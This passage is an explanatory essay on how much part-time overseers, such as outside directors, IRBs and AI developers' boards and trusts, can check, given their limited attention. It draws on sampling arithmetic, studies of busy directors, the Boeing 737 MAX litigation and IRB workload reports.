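# Part-time overseers of full-time organizations: how much AI developers' boards, trusts and committees can check

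## What part-time oversight is and why attention limits it

In part-time oversight, people who mainly work elsewhere have a duty to check an organization. Company boards include outside directors (in Britain, non-executive directors), who are not employees of the company. Universities and hospitals run institutional review boards, which must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Members of hospital ethics committees and the panels that judge grant applications likewise hold other jobs, meet at intervals, and judge work that other people do full time. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have such bodies, including OpenAI's safety committee (and the board before it) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

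Suppose five people with other jobs must judge an organization of 2,000 employees, and each spends 100 hours a year on it, including preparation. Together they spend 500 hours. If each employee works 1,800 hours a year, the staff work 3.6 million hours, or 7,200 for every hour of oversight. The five can therefore follow only a tiny fraction of the organization's work.

Part-time overseers need legal power, information and attention to do their job. Legal power is the ability to make binding decisions, such as refusing approval, dismissing a manager or demanding a document. Information is access to the facts needed to make a judgment. Attention is the time to read those facts and think about them. Having one doesn't guarantee the others. A committee with a veto and a right to every file may still approve a plan that its members had ten minutes to read, and a committee that reads everything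 may change nothing because it has no veto. The focus here is attention because part-time membership reduces it most directly. Power and information matter mostly where they explain why extra hours would or would not have helped.

### The attention budget

A body's attention budget is the number of its members multiplied by the hours each gives in a year. Attention per item is that budget divided by the number of items that need a decision. If the five overseers face 1,000 items a year, their 500 hours come to half an hour per item. This assumes that they divide the items among themselves and rely on one another's reading. If all five must read an item before they vote on it, each has six minutes for it.

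Dividing the reading among committee members also has a weakness. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, observe that a voter who studies what politicians do also benefits those who don't, so each voter is tempted to leave the studying to others. Committee members face the same temptation with a long annex, and may read for less time than they nominally have available.

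More disclosure does not relieve the shortage of attention and can make it worse. Herbert Simon argued this in a 1971 essay on the design of organizations, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the work therefore falls on the reader. An organization can send its five overseers a 400-page file with little effort, but they have to spend their evenings reading it.

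Simon concluded from this that a new unit or computer system lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out. *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (Simon, 1978) cites early "management information systems" as a failure by that standard, because they flooded executives with trivial data and distracted them from more important matters until they learned to ignore the output. The rule also applies to staff whom an overseer hires. An analyst who cuts 400 pages to four frees some of the overseer's attention, but one who attaches a 40-page commentary to the 400 pages uses up more of it.

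In the same lecture Simon compared a government making important new policy to a machine that can attend to only one thing at a time. Other concerns have to wait, however pressing they are, and as the agenda fills up, public life starts to look like a series of crises. A committee that meets four times a year is an extreme case, because one urgent matter can take a whole meeting, a quarter of its meeting time for the year. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, start their survey of research on attention in firms from Simon's 1971 sentence. They count corporate governance among the mechanisms that steer a firm's attention, which means that boards direct the attention of others while being short of it themselves.

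### Patrols and alarms

An overseer without time to check everything must choose how to look for problems. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways, using the US Congress's supervision of federal agencies as its example. In patrol oversight ("police patrols" in the article), the overseer looks for problems itself, by inspection or sampling. In alarm oversight ("fire alarms"), the overseer waits for others to report problems before looking into them.

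Patrols take a lot of resources. As Magazinnik (2020) describes them in *The Bureaucracy*, they involve reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the example of the appropriations subcommittees' annual budget hearings, where members question agency leaders whether or not anyone has complained. Patrols don't depend on informants, and they provide some deterrence because an agency that expects inspection has a reason to behave, but they miss whatever lies outside the sample.

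Alarms shift the work of watching to outsiders. Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators would prefer alarms, and that a Congress that rarely inspects its agencies may still be keeping them in check. Alarms appeal to part-time overseers because somebody else reads the 1,000 items, and the five overseers spend their 500 hours on the few that drew a complaint.

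But alarms fail in several ways. One is that they can come too late, because it usually takes a harm, or at least a visible breach, to set one off. The Congressional Research Service's own example is the 2014 inquiry into waiting times at hospitals for US military veterans. Congress investigated and legislated after news organizations and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported long delays, but by then veterans on the waiting lists had died.

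The people who raise alarms also have their own interests. Cameron and Gordon call them sentinels and review what happens when a sentinel is biased. Students complain to a professor when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low grade but not an unexpectedly high one, and an agency's clients protest when it wrongly refuses a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. An overseer who relies on such complaints learns about only one kind of error. A sentinel with extreme views complains so often that the overseer stops listening. In the elections that Cameron and Gordon model, a challenger's charges against an incumbent inform voters only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss the charges as fake, and voters will often disregard them. That condition is hard for part-time bodies to meet, because checking a technical complaint may take as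 long as the inspection it was meant to replace.

Secrecy can prevent alarms altogether. Amy Zegart, a scholar of US intelligence, told Farrell in an interview that Congress finds intelligence agencies hard to oversee because their work is classified. In other fields, information about what agencies do is public and interest groups examine it, but for intelligence Congress relies mainly on briefings. A company that keeps its unreleased products confidential puts its overseers in a similar position, unless employees are willing and able to report problems.

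### What a random sample catches

A patrol's yield can be calculated. Suppose an organization has N items, k of them bad, and the overseer picks n at random and reads them. Any particular bad item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If there are k bad items, the chance that all of them stay out is about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of drawing at least one is about

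1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

The formula is approximate because each item the overseer takes leaves fewer in the pile, so the draws are not quite independent. The difference is negligible when bad items are rare but can matter when they are common. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the example of a pile of 100 items, 50 of them bad. Drawing exactly one item hits a bad one half the time, while the formula gives 39.5 percent.

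The attention budget determines n. Suppose each of the five overseers needs five hours to read one item properly, or 25 hours in all. Their combined 500 hours then cover 20 of the 1,000 items. If only one item is bad, they have a 2 percent chance of finding it, and if five are bad, the chance of finding at least one is about 10 percent. The table gives the chances for larger budgets.

| Items read (of 1,000) | Hours needed | Chance if 1 is bad | Chance of at least one if 5 are bad | Chance of at least one if 50 are bad |
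|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 10% | 41% | over 99% |
| 450 | 11,250 | 45% | 95% | nearly 100% |

Sampling is thus a good way to find recurring problems but a poor way to find rare ones. A committee that reads 20 files will probably notice if one file in twenty is defective, but it will almost certainly miss a single grave mistake among the year's decisions. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest 2006) gives the sample needed for 95 percent confidence of finding at least one bad item, which is roughly N(1 − exp(−3/k)) for N items of which k are bad. For 1,000 items, the committee would have to read 58 if 50 are bad, 451 if five are bad, and 950 if only one is. At 25 hours an item, reading 451 items would occupy about six people full time. Five people with 100 hours each fall far short of that, though a modest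 paid staff could close the gap.

All these figures hold only if the reader recognizes every bad item they read. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), an arms-control paper about finding nuclear warheads in orbit, allows for missed detections by adding a factor κ, the chance that an inspector who examines an object carrying a warhead detects it. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − κn/N)^k. If our five overseers spot a defect only half the time, their 2 percent falls to 1 percent and their 10 percent to 5 percent.

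The same factor helps a busy committee decide whether to read a few items well or all of them badly. If the five skim all 1,000 items for half an hour each, and a skim exposes a defect one time in twenty, they catch a single bad item 5 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent if they read 20 items perfectly. Skimming loses this advantage for defects that only a long reading can expose, such as a flaw in how a test was designed, because the skimmer's κ for those defects is close to zero.

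A clean result from a small sample is also weak evidence that the whole pile is clean. If an overseer starts out thinking the pile is equally likely to hold five bad items or none, then reads 20 items and finds nothing wrong, they should still put the chance of five bad items at 47 percent.

### Who picks what the overseer sees

Random sampling needs a complete list of items and a draw that the organization does not control. Aslam, Popa and Rivest developed their version of the sample-size estimate, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, for election auditors, who can hope to meet both conditions. Part-time overseers rarely meet both, because managers write the agenda, present the proposal and choose the documents that the overseers read.

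The underlying problem is information asymmetry. The overseen organization knows more than the overseer and largely chooses what the overseer sees. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes three ways a legislator can find out what an agency is doing. She can monitor it directly, which takes time she wanted to save by delegating. She can rely on the agency's own report, but the agency may be reluctant to reveal what it knows. Or she can ask an informed third party, who may mislead her for reasons of his own. If none of these lets her tell good proposals from harmful ones, keeping a formal veto makes no difference, and she has in effect given up the decision.

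*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) describes the chance that an inspector examines an item as depending on the chance that the item comes to the inspector's attention and the chance that the inspector then examines it. Part-time overseers control only whether they examine what reaches them. If managers forward 100 of the 1,000 items and the five overseers read 20 of those, each forwarded item has a 20 percent chance of a proper reading. The other 900 have no chance, however diligent the overseers are.

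Managers can leave out problems without acting in bad faith, because they forward what they think is important and can't forward a problem that nobody inside has noticed. Selection by insiders can still work much better than a random draw if they forward bad items at a higher rate than good ones. Whether they do depends largely on their motives. Lupia and McCubbins are fairly optimistic about this. They argue that institutions can be designed to give informants a reason to be truthful, and they find that Congress often does this. But Congress has far more resources for doing so than five people with other jobs.

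The usual response to a long list is triage, sorting items so that only some receive full review, but this raises the same question of who does the sorting. The 2013 inspection paper allows an inspector to use known characteristics of items to decide which deserve a closer look, but cautions that every item that could be the bad one should have some chance of inspection. If a category never gets a full review, mistakes in it are likely to go unnoticed, whether accidental or deliberate.

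The organization also usually moves first. Magazinnik contrasts McCubbins and Schwartz's work with that of the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies respond to the procedures meant to control them and can write rules that limit their own choices in ways that suit them. The US health care law of 2010 ran to more than 2,400 pages without settling whether insured women would pay for contraception, and the health department settled it by rule. Overseers who see a proposal only when it is finished must find time to reconstruct the alternatives. In the 1971 essay, Simon recalled his father's advice never to sign in the presence of a salesman, because the flaw in a fast talker's argument tends to become clear the next day. A committee that votes on a presentation in the same meeting doesn't have that extra day to notice flaws.

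We can compare bodies as different as a hospital committee and a company board by asking how many hours the members give, who picks what they see, what they caught and missed, and what happened when somebody added hours or staff. The misses are the hardest to count, since most come to light only after a later alarm. The last question is the best test of whether attention was the limit. If it was, members should have caught more problems when they had more hours, but extra hours should have changed very little if they lacked power or were looking at a selection that left the problem out.

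## Outside directors of companies

A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, reject the budget and demand documents from management. Outside directors hold most of the seats on large American and British boards, so they seldom lack legal power. When they fail to stop something, the cause is more likely to be too little attention or information, or reluctance to use their power. Economists have several ways to tell these causes apart, and some of their studies are close to being experiments on attention.

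### Hours per board

The Institute of Directors in New Zealand's *Directors' Fees Report* (2026) puts an outside director's median workload at 175 hours a year, up from 161 in 2025. These hours are for a single board, as the New Zealand news site Scoop (2019) noted of an earlier edition. In the United States, the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart (2024) found an average of 242 hours at public companies and 148 at private ones, compared with 321 and 150 in an earlier survey.

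| Survey | Directors | Hours a year per board |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Directors in New Zealand, 2026 | All outside directors | 175 (median) |
| Institute of Directors in New Zealand, 2025 | Listed companies | 210 (median) |
| Institute of Directors in New Zealand, 2025 | Unlisted companies | 147 (median) |
| Institute of Directors in New Zealand, 2025 | Not-for-profit organizations | 138 (median) |
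| Spencer Stuart, 2024 | US public companies | 242 (average) |
| Spencer Stuart, 2024 | US private companies | 148 (average) |
| Spencer Stuart, earlier survey | Public companies, most complex board | 321 (average) |
| Spencer Stuart, earlier survey | Private companies, most complex board | 150 (average) |

Much of the spread is due to company type. Public companies have more committee work than private ones, and the audit committee takes the most time. In Spencer Stuart's earlier survey, 43 percent of public-company directors spent six or more hours a month on audit committee work, compared with 17 percent of private-company directors.

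The surveys also measure different things. Spencer Stuart counts travel to meetings and reports averages, which a few very heavy workloads can pull up. Its 321-hour figure is for each director's most complex board and comes from a follow-up survey with only 95 respondents. The difference between 321 and 242 therefore doesn't show that directors cut their work by a quarter. In the 2024 survey, 70 percent said their hours had gone up.

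Workloads also change from year to year. The Institute of Directors in New Zealand's *2025 Directors’ Fees Report* (2025) shows the median falling from 147 hours in 2020 to 111 in 2022, then rising to 178 in 2024. Edgar (2025), in *Governance insights from the Directors’ Fees Report 2025-26*, attributed the drop to 161 hours in 2025 to less time spent on duties outside meetings and preparation, such as coaching the chief executive, attending conferences and visiting sites to check health and safety. Site visits are a form of patrol oversight, so directors probably spent less time seeing the company for themselves. The longer trend seems to be upward. In Britain and Ireland, 80 percent of the outside directors who answered a survey by Korn Ferry, another search firm, said the role had become more time-consuming over the past five years.

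Even the higher figures amount to little time. Ten outside directors working 242 hours each supply 2,420 hours a year, about as much as 1.3 employees who work 1,800 hours. At 321 hours each, the ten would still supply less than two employees' time, and they would spend part of it traveling. Meetings take up only a fraction of the total. Trustees and council members of New Zealand's not-for-profit organizations had median workloads of between 126 and 146 hours, of which meetings took about 35.

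Many directors also divide their time among several boards. The median respondent in New Zealand held three directorships in 2025. About a third of respondents had turned down an appointment, and 73 percent of those gave lack of time as the main reason. Edgar takes this as a sign that the directors most at risk of overload are limiting themselves, though those who turned down appointments already held a median of five directorships.

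### What directors do with the time

In a 2025 survey described in *Three Areas Where Boards Spend Their Time But Don't See Results*, by O'Kelley, Fields and colleagues, 85 percent of directors ranked strategic planning among the two activities that took up most of their board's time. In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 74 percent of directors said their meetings were long enough to cover the relevant topics, although several complained that management's presentations took up too much of the meetings. The answers about meeting length are weak evidence that boards pay enough attention, because directors can't easily know what they would have found if they had paid more.

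Minutes of board meetings provide a more direct record. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held all or about half of the shares. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and recorded what each participant said. Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 decisions and updates by hand, noting whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal, asked for more information or took an initiative. Only 1 percent of the issues concerned strategy. This suggests that formal discussions of strategy were rare at these companies, though it doesn't flatly contradict the survey, since one long discussion of strategy counts as a single issue.

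The boards almost always approved what the chief executive proposed. They voted against the proposal in 0.9 percent of decisions and accepted only part of it in another 1.5 percent, so they refused something in about one decision in forty. For business matters, such as projects and investments, the rate was 1 percent. In 99 percent of decisions, the board considered only one option. Boards asked for further information or an update on 8 percent of issues, ranging from 1 to 21 percent across companies.

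A board may refuse few proposals because a chief executive who expects opposition changes or drops a proposal before the vote. The minutes can miss this because they don't record conversations outside the boardroom. In 63 percent of meetings, the boards asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. But a meeting covered about six issues on average, and the board did none of these things on four issues out of five.

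The minutes describe two large companies that asked their boards to approve costly early-retirement plans. At one, the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, directors received a detailed breakdown and still asked which employees would qualify and what kinds of workers would replace them. They waited until the following meeting to vote, when they had the answers and had had more time to think.

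Other cases had less to do with attention. Two boards thought that their company's annual budget was much too large. One sent it back with a demand for cuts. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget. These directors had read it and seen the problem, so more hours would hardly have changed the result. At another company, the chief executive stopped reporting the regular operating figures because they had become so bad. The directors pressed him to leave, but only after many months.

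Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach warn that their sample is small and unusual. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and better-paid directors may be more active. But earlier interviews with directors of large American companies also found that boards avoid confronting the chief executive, which suggests the pattern isn't peculiar to Israel or to state ownership.

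British directors name similar obstacles. The Institute of Directors surveyed its members for *NEDs reimagined* (2025), a review of the role of non-executive directors. Among the main obstacles, 48.7 percent of respondents listed reluctance to challenge management or major shareholders, and 44.7 percent listed poor information from management. The review recommended that boards give outside directors resources to gather and analyze information themselves, and that directors adopt relevant AI tools. Britain's corporate governance code already provides for such resources, but companies don't always supply them.

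### Busy boards

If attention limits what boards can do, companies whose directors sit on many other boards should have weaker oversight. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, tested this with data on 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They defined a busy outside director as one with three or more directorships, and a busy board as one where at least half of the outside directors were busy. About 21 percent of boards were busy.

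Companies with busy boards had somewhat lower market values relative to the book value of their assets, with a difference in the ratio of about 0.04. Their return on assets was 0.24 percentage points lower, which Fich and Shivdasani describe as a modest effect. The difference was clearer in decisions to dismiss a chief executive. When a company's performance relative to its industry fell by 50 percent, the chance that the board forced out the chief executive rose by 3.52 percentage points if the board wasn't busy, but by only 0.59 points if it was. Such dismissals are a more direct measure of oversight than share prices, although this result rests on only 58 forced departures.

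Share prices showed the same pattern. When a busy outside director announced a departure, the company's shares rose by an average of 1.33 percent more than expected from market movements, compared with 0.9 percent for other outside directors. When a director became busy by taking on another seat, shares in the companies where the director already served fell by about 1 percent.

Findings about busy directors depend heavily on how researchers measure busyness. Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, used the average number of seats per director and found no relation with company value. Fich and Shivdasani also found no relation when they used averages, but argued that one director with many seats can distort the figure. In 1993 the casino company MGM Grand had three outside directors who held eight, two and one directorships, an average of 3.7, but only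 one of them was busy. The six outside directors of Clorox, a maker of household products, averaged only 2.7, but half were busy. A majority measure makes sense if colleagues can cover for one overloaded director but not for several. Still, the finding deserves some caution because it does not hold under both reasonable definitions.

The effect of a director's workload is also hard to isolate. Directors with many seats may be unusually able, since successful directors are invited onto more boards, and their ability could hide the harm their workload does. A badly governed company may also choose directors who are too busy to ask questions, which would make the workload look more harmful than it is. Fich and Shivdasani compared each company with itself over time, which removes stable differences between companies, and found no sign that poor performance led companies to appoint busy directors.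 They couldn't rule out the effects of other things that changed at a company at the same time as its board.

### Sudden changes in workload

A better test uses an event that changes a director's workload for reasons unrelated to the company under study. Such an event changes the director's available time but not their talent, contacts or character. If the company then does worse than similar companies whose directors were unaffected, the lost attention is the most plausible cause.

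*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) used the deaths of directors to identify when their colleagues became busier. If a director sits on the boards of companies A and B, and a colleague on her committee at A dies, she must take over some of the colleague's work. That leaves her less time for B, although nothing about B has changed. The paper compared companies in B's position with companies whose directors also sat on the dead person's board but not on the same committee. Both groups were linked to the same death, but the extra committee work should fall mainly on directors in the first group.

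The study covered 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007 and 2,551 companies connected to them. After sudden deaths, shares in the companies whose directors had taken on extra work fell by 1.55 percent on average. Shares in the comparison companies rose by 0.19 percent, which is not statistically different from zero. The difference of 1.74 percentage points is the estimated effect of the extra workload. The restriction to sudden deaths matters because investors may have already reacted to expected deaths.

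A fall in the share price shows only that investors expected worse oversight. Falato and colleagues therefore also looked at later outcomes, and found that earnings figures became less reliable and chief executives extracted more pay. The share price fell further when the shared committee was the audit committee, and further still when the directors and their boards already had heavy workloads. A smaller sample of 189 chief executives' deaths gave similar results.

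Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, extended the approach to more common events, including serious illness or injury, major national or international awards, and trouble or upheaval at another company where the director had an important role. In a typical year, such events distracted 21.9 percent of independent directors at the 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies in their initial sample, from 2000 to 2013. Distraction is therefore normal, since a board with ten independent directors would have about two distracted in a typical year.

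Distracted directors were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings, and more likely to leave the board unexpectedly within two years. When the share of distracted directors rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies), return on assets fell by 2.9 percent relative to the median. These companies also made less profitable acquisitions and produced less reliable accounts.

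The details support attention as the cause. The accounts got worse mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, and acquisitions got worse mainly when they had experience of acquisitions. Distractions had no significant effect when the outside directors had business or family ties to the company and so were unlikely to be checking management closely anyway. Masulis and Zhang also got consistent results from illnesses, injuries and awards alone, which, unlike trouble at a second company, wouldn't be signs of a bad director who harms both companies. Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, found much the same with shocks to unrelated industries in which directors held other seats. Distracted directors attended fewer meetings, managers became less active, and the companies lost value.

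All these events take time away from directors. Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, studied mergers, which can give time back. When one company buys another, the target's board usually ceases to exist, so its directors have one seat fewer. Hauser found that the other companies these directors served became more profitable and had higher market values relative to book value, and that the directors became more likely to join board committees. This is the closest the literature comes to an experiment that gives directors more time, and the extra time seems to have helped.

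Mergers, however, are a less clean test than deaths. *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?* (2018) points out that a director who loses a seat gains time but also loses the information and contacts that came with the seat. Studies of mergers therefore measure the two effects together. Hauser's results suggest that the gain in time usually outweighed the loss.

This research mostly covers profits, share prices and accounts, which shareholders want directors to protect and researchers can measure at thousands of companies. None of the studies measures injuries, pollution or other harms to outsiders. Nor do they test whether distracted directors also miss safety warnings, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

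### Experience and contacts

Some economists think that limits on directorships would do more harm than good. A person who sits on several boards sees how other companies handle the same problems, knows more potential customers and investors, and has a reputation to protect. Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard found that share prices rose when companies announced that they were appointing a busy director. Fich and Shivdasani reexamined those figures and found that the gain came from companies that had no busy director before, where shares rose by 2.12 percent. For companies that already had at least one, the same data imply a fall of 1.22 percent. A company seems to benefit from its first well-connected director, but further ones mostly leave the board shorter of time.

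The benefit also depends on what a company needs. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, found that busy directors helped companies that had recently listed on the stock market. Young companies have more use for advice and introductions, while established ones have more need for someone to check management. The finding therefore only partly supports using busy directors as part-time overseers, because their other seats make them better advisers and an overseer's job is to check the organization.

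Ljungqvist and Raff (2017) argue that what a director learns at one company can make it easier to monitor another. If two companies face similar risks, for example, a crisis at the first may teach the director what to look for at the second. Their evidence suggests that directors who became busier on one board monitored more elsewhere when the boards complemented each other in this way, and less when they didn't. Seats and hours are therefore incomplete measures of a director's capacity to monitor, because an hour from a director with relevant experience can be worth several from someone else.

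Fich and Shivdasani declined to recommend a legal limit on directorships, partly because the prospect of further seats gives directors a reason to do the job well. Even so, by the time of Falato and colleagues' study, 74 percent of S&P 500 companies had set their own limits on how many boards their independent directors could sit on, up from 27 percent in 2006.

### When information is costly

An hour of a director's time is less useful if the director can't learn much in it. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied how the value of outside directors depends on the cost of information about the company. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, new American rules required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, and most of them to have a majority of independent directors on the board. Some companies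 already complied, but others had to appoint more outsiders. These forced appointments made it easier to separate the effect of adding outsiders from the effect of a company's success or troubles on its choice of directors.

To measure how hard it was for outside directors to learn about a company, the study used the work of stock analysts, who also try to understand companies from outside. A company counted as hard to understand if few analysts followed it, their earnings forecasts disagreed widely, and the forecasts were far off. When companies added outside directors, performance improved at those that were easy to understand and got worse at those that were hard to understand.

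This result helps explain why decades of research found no consistent effect of board independence. If outsiders help some companies and hurt others, the average can be close to zero. It also fits the findings on distraction. Masulis and Zhang describe a distracted director as one for whom information is temporarily harder to get, and who therefore relies more on what management provides. In both cases, the director has less independent knowledge on which to base a vote.

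Outside directors who know little about a company can harm it, because they take seats from insiders who know more, and managers must spend time explaining things to them or avoiding their mistakes. *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2008) found a related pattern among companies that spend heavily on research and development, where those with a larger share of insiders on the board had higher market values.

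This implies that outside directors start at a disadvantage in technically difficult companies, such as makers of aircraft, drugs or advanced AI. They need more hours to reach the same understanding, and many of the relevant facts exist only inside the company. Adding more outsiders with the same background and sources would do little to fix this. Directors with technical training, or independent staff who can explain the work to the board, would reduce the time and effort needed to get and understand the information.

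The implication has limits, however, because analysts' errors measure how hard a company's earnings are to predict, not how hard its technology is to understand. The study also measured financial performance. An outsider who delayed a profitable product by asking about safety would count against outside directors in such data, although an overseer concerned with public safety might want that delay.

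### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing is the best-documented recent case of a capable board overseeing technically difficult work. On October 29, 2018, a new 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after one sensor gave a wrong reading. Boeing's shareholders then sued its directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated.

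Delaware law requires directors to monitor their companies. Under the Court of Chancery's 1996 decision in Caremark, a case about a health-care company, directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings important risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and judges dismiss most of these suits early. In 2019, however, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal outbreak of listeria. The board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

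In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety and let the main claim against Boeing's directors go forward. According to the facts in her opinion, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board didn't discuss aircraft safety regularly. No procedure required managers to report on it, so they did so when they chose to, and what they reported was mostly favorable. Some people inside Boeing had seen warning signs about the 737 MAX before the first crash, but these didn't reach the directors.

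No director could have missed the first crash, but the board responded slowly, according to the opinion. It first met to discuss the crash on November 23, more than three weeks later, in a telephone call that directors were free to skip. Directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to postpone their own investigation while regulators completed theirs.

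These facts are allegations from the shareholders' complaint. When a court decides whether to dismiss a suit, it must accept the plaintiffs' specific allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in their favor. The shareholders had obtained internal board documents before filing, which makes their account more credible than most, but Boeing's directors never had to answer it at trial. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

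If the account is right, the directors' lack of time was only part of the problem. Boeing had about 153,000 employees at the end of 2018. Twelve outside directors working 242 hours each would have supplied about one hour for every 95,000 hours of staff work, so they could not have followed the engineering in detail. But they could have reserved some of their hours for safety, and the opinion suggests that they didn't. Safety was like a category of items that never receives a full review. If the directors had worked more hours with the same agenda and the same reports from managers, they would probably have spent them on production schedules and finances.

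It is less clear that a safety committee would have prevented the crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had engineers and a legal duty to examine the aircraft, had certified it. A few directors meeting every other month might not have found a flaw that the regulator missed. They would have had a much better chance after the first crash, when even a non-specialist could have asked managers what evidence they had that it wouldn't happen again.

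Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, with a retired admiral as its first chair. This gave safety a place on the agenda and made specific directors responsible for it. On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow repairs to nearby rivets, and nobody had recorded the removal.

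A part-time committee that checks samples will almost never find a defect as rare as four bolts missing from one aircraft, and searching the files wouldn't have helped because the record didn't exist. The committee's failure to prevent the accident is therefore weak evidence against having such a committee. However, the investigators' final report in 2025 traced the accident to a wider problem. Boeing hadn't given factory workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow its procedure for removing parts, and the FAA had failed to correct repeated violations of that procedure. Small samples can catch a recurring fault like that if somebody compares what happens on the factory floor with the paperwork. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing's safety culture for the FAA reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees saw it very differently, so a committee that heard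 mainly from senior managers would have had trouble learning how the factory worked.

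## Institutional review boards and research on human subjects

The law determines what an institutional review board (IRB) must judge, so it has less choice than Boeing's directors, who could leave aircraft safety off their agenda. In the United States, IRBs must review most research on human subjects that receives federal money or tests new drugs or medical devices. An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. Because it has this veto and, in principle, a complete list of the studies it must check, its main shortages are likely to be attention and information.

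### What an IRB decides

Congress made IRBs a condition of federal health research funding in 1974, after the Tuskegee study was exposed. The US Public Health Service had followed African American men with syphilis for decades and did not offer them penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. Regulations known as the Common Rule now govern most federally funded research on human subjects, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for studies of the products it regulates.

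An IRB needs at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Many boards are larger, but in the 1990s boards of 15 to 20 members often had only one or two outsiders. Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that subjects will be selected fairly. It must also check that subjects will learn enough to give informed consent. Where relevant, it considers privacy, safety monitoring of data, and extra protection for vulnerable people such as children and prisoners.

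*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes how federal rules match the level of review to a study's risk. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt from IRB review. Certain minimal-risk studies, meaning those no riskier than daily life or a routine medical examination, can receive expedited review by one experienced member. Riskier studies go to the full board, where a majority of members must be present, including a nonscientist. A revision of the Common Rule that took effect between 2018 and 2020 widened the exempt category and ended annual reviews for many minimal-risk studies. This leaves boards more time for riskier research, as long as each study's risk has been judged correctly.

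### Minutes per protocol

In 1998, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) warned that institutional review boards (IRBs) were reviewing "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". The inspector general's report, *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), drew on visits to six large academic health centers, attendance at board meetings and information from about 75 IRBs. At the centers, initial reviews had risen by an average of 42 percent in five years. Some were reviewing more than 2,000 protocols (written study plans), while staff and budgets at many boards had stayed the same.

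The centers' most recent meetings typically lasted about two and a half hours. On average, the agenda held 18 initial reviews, 9 expedited reviews, 43 protocol amendments and 21 reports of adverse events (harms to subjects during a study). That makes 91 items in 150 minutes, or about 100 seconds each. If a board had spent the whole meeting on the 18 new studies, each would have received a little over eight minutes. The inspector general also cited a 1996 GAO finding that some boards spent only one or two minutes on a study.

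Meeting time understates the attention a protocol receives, because members also read before they meet. Many boards assign one or two members to study each protocol and summarize it for the rest. Some boards said little or nothing about a study unless an assigned reviewer raised a concern. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues similarly found that the chair and assigned reviewers at eight leading medical centers contributed substantially to discussions, while other members added little. They concluded that smaller boards might do the work equally well.

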